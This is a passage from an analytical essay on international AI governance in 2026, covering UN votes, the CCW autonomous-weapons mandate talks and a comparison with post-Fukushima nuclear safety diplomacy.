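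That remark clarifies the American position more than the complaints about globalism do. The leader in a race gains less from mutual restraint than the countries behind it, and gives up more by opening its laboratories to inspection. A hotline requires neither restraint nor inspection, and it helps both countries if an accident looks like an attack. It is a reasonable measure for two rivals to agree on, but it does not prevent accidents, and each government decides for itself what to report. A few days later, Trump turned to American companies for the Joint Commitment.

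Singapore went further than any other government that month. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the General Assembly on 27 September that the UN should consider treating AI as it had treated climate change, including "the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and procedures and leaves the demanding obligations to later agreements, so it would give AI rules a legal basis without necessarily requiring much of states at first. Balakrishnan presented it as one option to explore and also suggested an institution for technical standards. Singapore had signed the Call because "effective safeguards will require international cooperation", Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

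### The Paris Call, Britain and Japan

France produced its own text on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Call for Control among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for it, so France's absence in September was probably not a rejection of that call. The Paris Call's signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards.

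Six countries signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Only France, the host, had not already signed the Call for Control. The Paris Call also added ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, which promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta did not sign. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties (Libnanews, 2026, *International security of the AI*).

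The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. The leaders of Britain and Japan also took part without signing, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position is close to the classic argument for voluntary cooperation, that governments can share expertise and keep their own rules. It also fits Japan's earlier support for keeping companies out of the Council of Europe's treaty.

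Britain's position is harder to classify. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and in November he offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute. But Britain signed neither of the autumn's texts. It may be avoiding any text that the United States has declined to sign, as it seems to have done at the summits. A more generous explanation is that it hopes to mediate between the United States and China and prefers not to commit itself beforehand. Both countries belong to the G20, as do India and Russia, and the group works by consensus. A G20 agreement would therefore cover nearly all frontier development, but it could go no further than the least willing of these governments allowed.

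### The November 2026 vote on Russia's draft

In late November the UN held its first publicly contested vote of the autumn on AI governance, in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters. Russia proposed a draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and seeks wider access for developing countries.

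The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian media reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, reported 47. The higher figure seems slightly more likely because it brings the number of states voting or abstaining to 183, in line with the 184 and 183 on two other drafts the committee approved, while 42 would bring it to 178. But one of those other drafts also had 47 abstentions, so somebody may have copied the number from one result to the other.

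The governments that voted against gave quite different reasons:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.
- Ireland, for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had taken place.
- Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

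Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against. The leaders of Norway, Ireland, Canada and Australia had signed the Call for Control two months earlier, but their governments now voted with the one that had denounced such schemes. Norway had helped write the proposal for a UN institution with verification powers, so its vote against a Russian text on the UN's role cannot mean that it wants the UN to stay out of AI. The no votes are therefore not a reliable guide to which governments favour voluntary commitments.

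The yes votes do not identify supporters of binding rules either, because the resolution was non-binding and concerned two bodies that cannot make rules. China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune, and many of them probably cared most about access to the technology. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates that the General Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. India belongs to Pax Silica, as do the Netherlands and Germany, which again shows that membership of one group is a poor predictor of a government's vote in another.

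Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions on important issues. This is partly true of the United States, which does not want the UN to take such decisions. It is much less true of the EU, which objected that Russia was trying to settle questions before the proper negotiations. Hostility towards Russia may also have influenced the vote, as may the general mood of the committee, which took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved. The United States even voted against a draft on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

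The committee can pass a text by simple majority, so no single state could block Russia's draft, even though Britain appealed to consensus. But the draft's 79 supporters make up only 41% of the UN's members and do not include the United States. The majority could pass a resolution but could not make the powers outside it take part in whatever it supports. The resolution of August 2025, which no state opposed in a vote, has a better claim to represent the whole membership, though its limits were the trade-off for that wider support.

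The draft goes to the full General Assembly in December 2026. All member states sit in both bodies, so it will probably pass there by a similar margin.

### Positions at the end of 2026 and the review of the Compact

The table shows what each government has asked for and how it acted on the two autumn 2026 texts that most clearly divided UN members.

| Government | Approach to frontier AI rules | Call for Control, September 2026 | Russia's draft, November 2026 |
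|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects global governance; accepts some voluntary texts and a hotline with China | Did not sign | No |
| China | UN framework by consensus | Did not sign | Yes |
| EU | Binding rules at home; independent science at the UN | Commission signed | No |
| Norway | International institution able to verify | Launched it with Finland | No |
| Britain | Global agreement through the G20 in 2027 | Did not sign | No |
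| Japan | Technical cooperation, with different national approaches | Did not sign | No |
| India | Access and development, through voluntary initiatives | Did not sign | Yes |
| Group of 77 | Capacity-building and full inclusion of developing countries | Some members signed, including Kenya and South Africa | Divided |

Japan comes closest to being a consistent member of the coalition that favours voluntary commitments. The United States is better described as opposed to international governance of frontier AI, except for texts that promote the industry. China's position is the least certain, because "consensus-based" could describe a binding treaty or a series of non-binding declarations, and China has not said which it wants.

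The next formal opportunity to change the UN's role is the review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. Before the review, governments will hold consultations on common priorities for AI governance, drawing on the summaries from Geneva and New York. At the review they could renew the panel and the Dialogue, let the Dialogue produce negotiated outcomes, start talks on a legal instrument on AI, or end the UN's work on the subject. Oweke explains that many developing countries prefer the UN because they want a say before the rules are set, having had to fight to change existing rules on matters such as tax.

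The timing favours governments that want no more than the present arrangement. The review period ends before the next American president takes office in January 2029, so unless the administration changes its mind, the United States will take part as an opponent. Supporters of stronger rules are also divided, since the European governments that want verification and many of the developing countries that want a larger UN role voted on opposite sides in November.

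The Dialogue's mandate adds to the problem. According to Brookings, the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a three-year term. Unlike the established regimes that Hovi and Sprinz discuss, the Dialogue would end if governments failed to agree on a renewal. A government that wants the UN out of AI governance would therefore not have to win a vote at the review.

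## Autonomous weapons talks and the consensus rule

Governments have kept military AI out of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. They discuss AI in weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Those talks have little to do with the safety of frontier models, but they are the best-documented case of states bargaining over AI rules by consensus. In November 2026 delegates and journalists recorded several drafts of one sentence. Their records show which words were removed, roughly when, and sometimes who objected.

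Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

### The convention and its expert group

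Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has 128 parties. The convention is a framework, with specific rules in five protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The latest protocol dates from 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold works for Lex International, a philanthropic fund that supports a treaty on autonomous weapons.

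The parties decide by consensus and cannot settle even a procedural dispute by majority vote. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the talks has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia and the United States could let the others write one and stay out. Both resist even starting negotiations, which suggests that they expect a treaty to constrain them anyway. Other governments and campaigners could press them to follow its standards, much as they have pressed countries that never joined the landmine ban.

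The issue of autonomous weapons reached the UN in 2013 through a report to the Human Rights Council, according to Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation (interviewed in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*). The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject the same year. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a group of governmental experts, which has considered options ranging from a treaty to no new measures (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

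The United States has long preferred a voluntary text on autonomous weapons. It proposed a non-binding code of conduct in December 2021 (AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*), and in 2022 it made a joint proposal with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Britain, Canada and Japan also sided with the United States on private companies in the Council of Europe's AI convention. The United States told Breaking Defense (2023) that the experts should first clarify how existing law applies, and only then could they "responsibly develop" a treaty, so it had not ruled one out at that stage.

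In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument (United Nations, 2025). The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this a "carefully crafted formula". An instrument could be a treaty or a set of guidelines, so states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted guidelines could both accept the mandate without settling their disagreement.

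### Fifteen hours of amendments in September 2026

The experts worked from a draft called the rolling text. The December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*) opens with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph one week and reopen it in the last hour of the talks. Even the opening description of an autonomous weapon still had words in square brackets, meaning they were not yet agreed.

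The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, after a session that ran into the next morning. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened the report by removing references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. They also narrowed the relevant law from international law as a whole, as in earlier drafts, to international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

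The Washington Post reconstructed the last session from documents and three people familiar with it. American and Russian delegates amended the text for about 15 hours behind closed doors, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Each country brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the other delegations, and the smaller delegations could not keep up. One participant called the process "death by a thousand paper cuts". The two countries also got a provision removed that called for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

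The tactic was to wear down opponents through a series of small amendments. Each was too minor to justify breaking up the talks, and the work of resisting them fell hardest on the smallest delegations. The final report still describes autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

### Proposals and head counts before the conference

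The parties hold a review conference every five years, and the one that opened on 16 November 2026 had to decide what would follow the experts' report. Governments and officials had put forward four main proposals:

| Proposed by | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiation in 2027, producing a draft protocol that year |
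| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, producing a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding |
| United States | Five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument |

The seven countries' timetable comes from Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), and the European proposal comes from a Reuters report in Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026). Schialer's plan was a concession to slower governments, although it gave negotiators only five more days than the seven countries had asked for.

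The United States defended its proposal in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026) summarises in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Washington argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with the American timetable, since Washington wanted five years to write voluntary rules and the seven countries proposed to draft a treaty in one. Ratification would add time, but a treaty drafted in 2027 could still be in force before the voluntary rules were finished.

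Supporters of a treaty cited several counts of states, which measure different things. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. This was firmer than UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 a year earlier, which asked the parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". But it still called for an "instrument" rather than a treaty, so the 163 states cannot all be counted as supporters of a treaty.

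A better measure is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference. Even that count may include governments that were only open to the idea. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that The Guardian described European and NATO states, China and Iran as expressing support or willingness for a new protocol.

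Support for starting negotiations had also grown quickly, from over 40 states to over 70 during one week of talks in March (WILPF, a women's peace organisation). Human Rights Watch reported that it had reached 76 states by September, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 made up 55% of the parties, which would have been enough to open negotiations under a simple majority rule.

### Monday: observers and the agenda

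Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the talks, objecting to letting observers, including the EU and civil society groups, take part in the debate, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, had to stop the proceedings before noon to consult delegations privately, and six hours later he still had no solution.

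The previous week, two annual meetings on existing protocols had ended without adopting their agendas for the same reason. According to Løvold, Russia wanted observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day, without "politicised" statements, and wanted the slot to stop if any state complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States and Britain also objected. On the Monday no other state backed Russia, according to *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, a dpa report in IBTimes UK.

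Russia's tactic was to withhold consent to the procedure until the others gave way on something else. Campaigners thought Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, while Russia complained that the EU was abusing its observer status to condemn the war. The complaint was probably at least partly sincere, because Russia made similar demands at the annual meeting of November 2024, when the experts still had two years to work and no decision on a treaty was due. That meeting was held in informal mode, as Varella (2024) described in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

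Whatever the motive, the dispute helped those who opposed a treaty. The conference lost most of its first day, and much of the bargaining then took place in informal meetings closed to the public. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that the conference also left no time to review how states apply the convention's existing rules. Repeated disputes like this make it hard to find a chair. A year earlier, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) had noted that no delegation seemed willing to preside over the review conference.

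### Thursday to Saturday: from "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028 had the backing of a clear majority early in the week. The fullest account of what happened to it is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

| Time | Wording under discussion | Tactic or concession |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 | Opening proposal |
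| Thursday evening | Square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" | Rival wording |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law | Ambiguous compromise |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | Successive concessions by the majority |
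| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal status postponed |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no "prohibitions and restrictions" | Holding out after the concessions |

The alternative verbs in Thursday's bracketed text came from the 2023 mandate. If they had been adopted, the experts would have had much the same instructions as in the previous three years. Under the consensus rule, a delegation loses almost nothing by proposing a different word.

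Opponents also sought to change the content. By Thursday the draft described a text that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". A protocol on those terms would have been legally binding but might have added almost nothing, which is close to the American view that existing law is enough. In Raustiala's terms, opponents were trying to weaken the substance in case they lost the fight over form.

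Løvold reports that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework. A vague term can let both sides claim success, but this one lasted only a few hours, perhaps because it contained the word "protocol", which one side wanted to keep and the other to remove.

In the corridors, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Such a claim is hard to check and leaves nobody in the room to persuade. The Russian delegates also used up time. On Thursday they demanded changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On Friday they repeatedly took the floor with objections and minor amendments, according to the Reuters report *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer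 robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The talks were due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday, and most of the majority's concessions came after that. The deadline put more pressure on the treaty's supporters because the experts' mandate was about to expire, as SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, had pointed out a year earlier. Without a decision the whole process might have ended, and a government that could accept that lost nothing by letting the talks run late. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven countries that had asked for a protocol within a year.

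Russia might have accepted the word "negotiate" if the other states had insisted on it at 2 a.m., when the draft no longer promised a treaty anyway, but the majority did not test this. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had advised states to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol. The governments that wanted a treaty evidently thought a weak mandate was better than none.

### How far the accounts agree

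Løvold wants a treaty and has an interest in stressing what the other side removed, but other sources confirm the main points. Reuters saw a draft on Friday that asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", which closely matches the wording Løvold gives for that afternoon. Thöni said that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to an Al Jazeera report summarised in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. The Guardian gives the same final wording and reports that the conference ended just before 5 a.m. The evidence is weaker for the drafts from the early hours, and for the claim that Russia objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", which Løvold himself qualifies with "reportedly".

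The accounts differ most on the American role. Løvold describes the United States and Russia as gradually weakening the text together. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts could be right, because Washington wanted a consensus on something non-binding. It could propose weaker wording in good faith while Russia's refusals made that wording look like the only way to break the deadlock. *Banner and Backbone* makes a similar point about the other sceptical governments, which kept the voluntary option open without having to block anything in public.

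The list of those governments also varies. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were resisting binding rules. The Guardian's list of governments that advocated a non-binding agreement includes France and Germany, while NPR counted both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The contradiction is probably due to the proposal that France and Germany made with Britain, which favoured negotiations but left the legal status open. France also tried to win support for a text that mixed binding and non-binding provisions, roughly as the drafts did on Friday night. The EU diplomats may have preferred not to name EU members.

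Russia and China are both hard to place in a coalition that favours voluntary commitments. Russia rejected even a negotiation that could have ended in a non-binding result, but in the same month it asked the General Assembly to support the UN's role in non-military AI. China abstained in October, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

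### Progress or an empty mandate

The final mandate gives the expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal status, including that of a binding protocol. Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed". Thöni used the same phrase, and the Swiss foreign ministry described the outcome as a significant step forward, in a press release quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Both had reason to think well of the conference because Switzerland had chaired it. Nakamitsu had less reason to, because the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, and she acknowledged that one could see the glass as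 half empty.

Campaigners criticised the agreement to extend U.N. talks on autonomous weapons. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International accused governments of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest.

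The new mandate is a modest advance on the 2023 one. The experts now have to write an instrument rather than only elements of one, and they may discuss its legal status openly. The verb "elaborate" matters less than the night's bargaining suggests, because the General Assembly also used it in the mandate for the UN convention against cybercrime, a binding treaty that Russia had proposed. The more serious losses were "protocol", which would have settled the legal status, and "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have guaranteed some content.

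The main difficulty, as the campaigners say, is that any binding protocol in 2028 will again need the consent of Russia and the United States, and nothing in the mandate makes that consent more likely. Underdal's law, that the least enthusiastic party sets the limit of an agreement, describes the result well. But both governments made small concessions. The United States had asked for five years and accepted two, and Russia, which had preferred open-ended discussions, accepted a deadline and a text.

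Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto. In March, the chair of the expert group warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. In the week before the conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare a parallel process. Russia still blocked consensus, perhaps because a treaty made without it would not legally bind it. Leaving would also mean giving up the two-year process that supporters had just made concessions to obtain. Many governments will therefore probably wait until 2028 to decide.

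### The military AI summits

Some governments also discuss military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. Like the AI safety summits, these produce voluntary declarations that each government can choose whether to endorse. Around 60 countries endorsed each of the first two texts, a "call to action" in The Hague in 2023 and a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both, but China endorsed only the first. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

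The A Coruña text is not legally binding. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment, thorough testing, and training for operators. Signatories are also to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even when these were not legally binding. Other delegates blamed tensions between the United States and Europe, which made some countries hesitant to sign joint statements. The American withdrawal also followed a change of administration, as it did at the Paris AI summit. The fall from about 60 signatures to 35 is therefore only weak evidence that more specific wording reduces support. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben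 Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but feared limiting themselves while their adversaries did not.

A Coruña also weakens one of the arguments in the American working paper. The United States objected that a treaty would divide countries into those that had ratified it and those that had not, but the voluntary text also divided them, and the United States was among those that did not sign. The CCW avoided that division in November by requiring everyone's consent, but as a result its mandate contains no principles.

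## Nuclear safety after Chernobyl and Fukushima

In 2015, governments that wanted stricter rules for nuclear power plants settled for a declaration without legal force, although the treaty they hoped to change allowed amendments by a two-thirds vote. That procedure was easier than the one at the 2026 autonomous weapons conference, where any one government could stop a treaty by withholding consent. But a successful vote to amend the nuclear treaty would not have bound the countries that ran many of the world's reactors.

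### A binding treaty without inspectors

The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 spread radioactive dust across much of Europe and drew attention to the other Soviet-designed reactors, many of which lacked basic safety features. Governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1992 to 1994. The convention is legally binding, and by 2015 it had 77 parties, including every country with nuclear power plants except Iran.

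The drafters chose general principles, such as having an independent regulator, over detailed technical standards. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes this as a way to win wide support, particularly from countries with Soviet-designed reactors. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the negotiators also removed any provision that would have given the IAEA real power to inspect or close substandard reactors. Russia and Bulgaria, which had some of the most hazardous plants, were among the first to endorse the treaty. They would presumably have been slower to accept one that let inspectors shut those plants down.

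The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) relies on reports from its parties. Article 5 requires each party to report on how it has carried out its obligations before every review meeting, normally held once in three years. The other parties read the report and send written questions. Delegations then present their reports in closed sessions of small country groups, and each group agrees by consensus on a list of good practices and of challenges to follow up at the next meeting. In the 2026 cycle, the parties asked 5,481 written questions and left 79 unanswered, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). France received more than 240, according to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) by the French regulator, ASNR.

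Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, said in 1994 that these meetings would "verify implementation" of the convention (IAEA). This overstated their role, because reviewers work from what each government writes about itself, and a party that ignores their criticism faces no penalty. The IAEA sends expert missions to plants only when a government invites them.

According to documents that Bloomberg obtained under freedom of information law (*U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*), other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) criticised Japan at the 2008 review meeting for being slow to overhaul a reporting system that had used falsified inspection data. They also urged it to check how safe its reactors were against earthquakes. In its next report, in 2010, Japan asserted that it "has ensured implementation of the CNS". *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear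 Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) concludes that Japan had apparently not met the convention's standards on regulatory independence and safe siting when the tsunami struck in March 2011.

The reviewers had therefore found real weaknesses, but they could not make Japan act on them. The Japanese public could not add pressure either, because the criticism stayed confidential. A former French envoy to the convention called its opacity "shocking". It is unclear whether acting on the criticism would have prevented the meltdowns, since the reviewers' questions were about earthquakes and a tsunami did the damage.

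### The Swiss amendment and its opponents

Right after the Fukushima accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA peer reviews and safety standards compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected the proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to Hibbs.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, a new paragraph in Article 18, which covers design and construction. Under the proposal, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), plants would have to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". These objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements".

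The proposed paragraph was less strict than the dispute over it suggests. It contained no number or deadline, and the parties would still have had to decide what it required in practice. The word "appropriate" left each government considerable discretion, and compliance would have been checked only through the same reports and peer review as before.

In April 2014 two thirds of the parties voting agreed to call a diplomatic conference on the proposal to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Switzerland's regulator said that everyone accepted the lesson behind the proposal but that opponents did not want to amend the treaty (ENSI's *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014)). The Americans complained that the Europeans had ambushed them by calling the vote.

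The United States, Russia and Canada opposed the amendment. Russia had asked for compulsory reviews three years earlier, and it is unclear why it turned against a binding rule. The positions of China and India are harder to determine. Diplomats told Bloomberg that both had given the proposal some support, since strict standards cost less at new plants than at old ones, but the Swiss regulator later listed both among the countries that had not consented.

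The most obvious objection was cost. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, and the United States had about 100 of the total. Countries with older plants argued that they would have to close them because modern safety features would be prohibitively expensive or impossible to add. Électricité de France was spending about $13 billion, or about $220 million per reactor, on extra safety at its 59 reactors, including reinforced bunkers for back-up power. American utilities planned to spend about $3 billion, or about $30 million per reactor, mostly on portable generators and cooling reserves. Hibbs explains that European utilities could afford continual upgrades because they had worked in highly regulated, monopolistic markets, while American plants had to compete.

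The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2014) told two senators that reports attributing US opposition to cost were "not correct". The NRC gave no other reason in its letter, but said that more countries were questioning whether an amendment was necessary. Cost was probably part of the explanation, since cheap natural gas had put the American nuclear industry under pressure. The industry also stood to suffer if foreigners concluded that the United States took safety less seriously than Europe did.

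In public, opponents relied more on the argument that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments when the aim was to improve safety quickly (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). They had a point, because an amendment would take effect only once three quarters of the parties (58 of 77) had ratified it. Twenty parties could have held it up by doing nothing. Hibbs mentions a 2005 amendment to another nuclear treaty that was still not in force ten years later. But some of the governments that warned of delay were the ones whose own ratification was in doubt.

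They also warned that obligations would be uneven, since the new paragraph would bind only the states that ratified it. A senior State Department official told Reuters that the Swiss were trying "to drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen" and would fundamentally damage the convention (Dahl, in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*). Some diplomats feared that a more punishing treaty would put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review.

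The American AP1000 is designed to keep a molten core inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a "core catcher" outside it. Manufacturers urged their governments to ensure that no rule would make their own design non-compliant or favour a competitor's.

The amendment would have required very little change from its supporters. Swiss law already required operators to upgrade existing plants, and in July 2014 the EU adopted a binding directive to similar effect. The Swiss regulator expected votes from countries with such laws and from countries without any nuclear plants. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the amendment had almost no depth for the states that wanted it and a great deal for the United States. Neighbours of a nuclear plant have a legitimate interest in its safety, because fallout crosses borders. But the number of supporters would have been a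 poor measure of how much any state was willing to change.

### The Vienna Declaration of February 2015

The convention required the conference to make every effort to reach consensus, but two thirds of all the parties, or 52 of 77, could adopt an amendment without it. The 28 EU countries and Switzerland would have needed 23 more votes, which was possible given how many parties had no reactors, but Switzerland did not try. Hans Wanner, the head of its regulator, said that forcing a vote would have been "counterproductive", because a large number of reactors would have stayed exempt without the consent of countries such as the United States, China and India (ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*).

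By then the parties had also decided not to vote at the conference. A working group under Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador, had met eight times from July 2014, and its participants thought the conference should proceed by consensus. Grossi proposed a declaration instead of the amendment, and the group worked on the draft before the conference opened.

American officials had prepared carefully for the conference. Afterwards, Mamish (2015), the NRC's director of international programmes, thanked a colleague for helping to develop "regulatory technical redlines" that the diplomats built on during the negotiations. "Redlines" here could mean limits or edits to a draft. Mamish also mentioned the federal agencies with an interest in "the stable continuation of the current CNS", an outcome the United States broadly achieved.

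The conference could have lasted up to five days but finished in one. On 9 February 2015 the 71 parties present concluded that they could not agree on the amendment, and adopted the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) by consensus.

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on parties that ratified it | None; principles guide the parties "as appropriate" |
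| New plants | Prevent accidents; avoid long-term contamination outside the plant | Similar, and avoid early releases or ones large enough to need long-term protective measures |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives; make "appropriate" improvements | Assess safety regularly; make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time |
| Start | After three quarters of the parties ratified | Immediately |
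| Follow-up | National reports and peer review | National reports and peer review |

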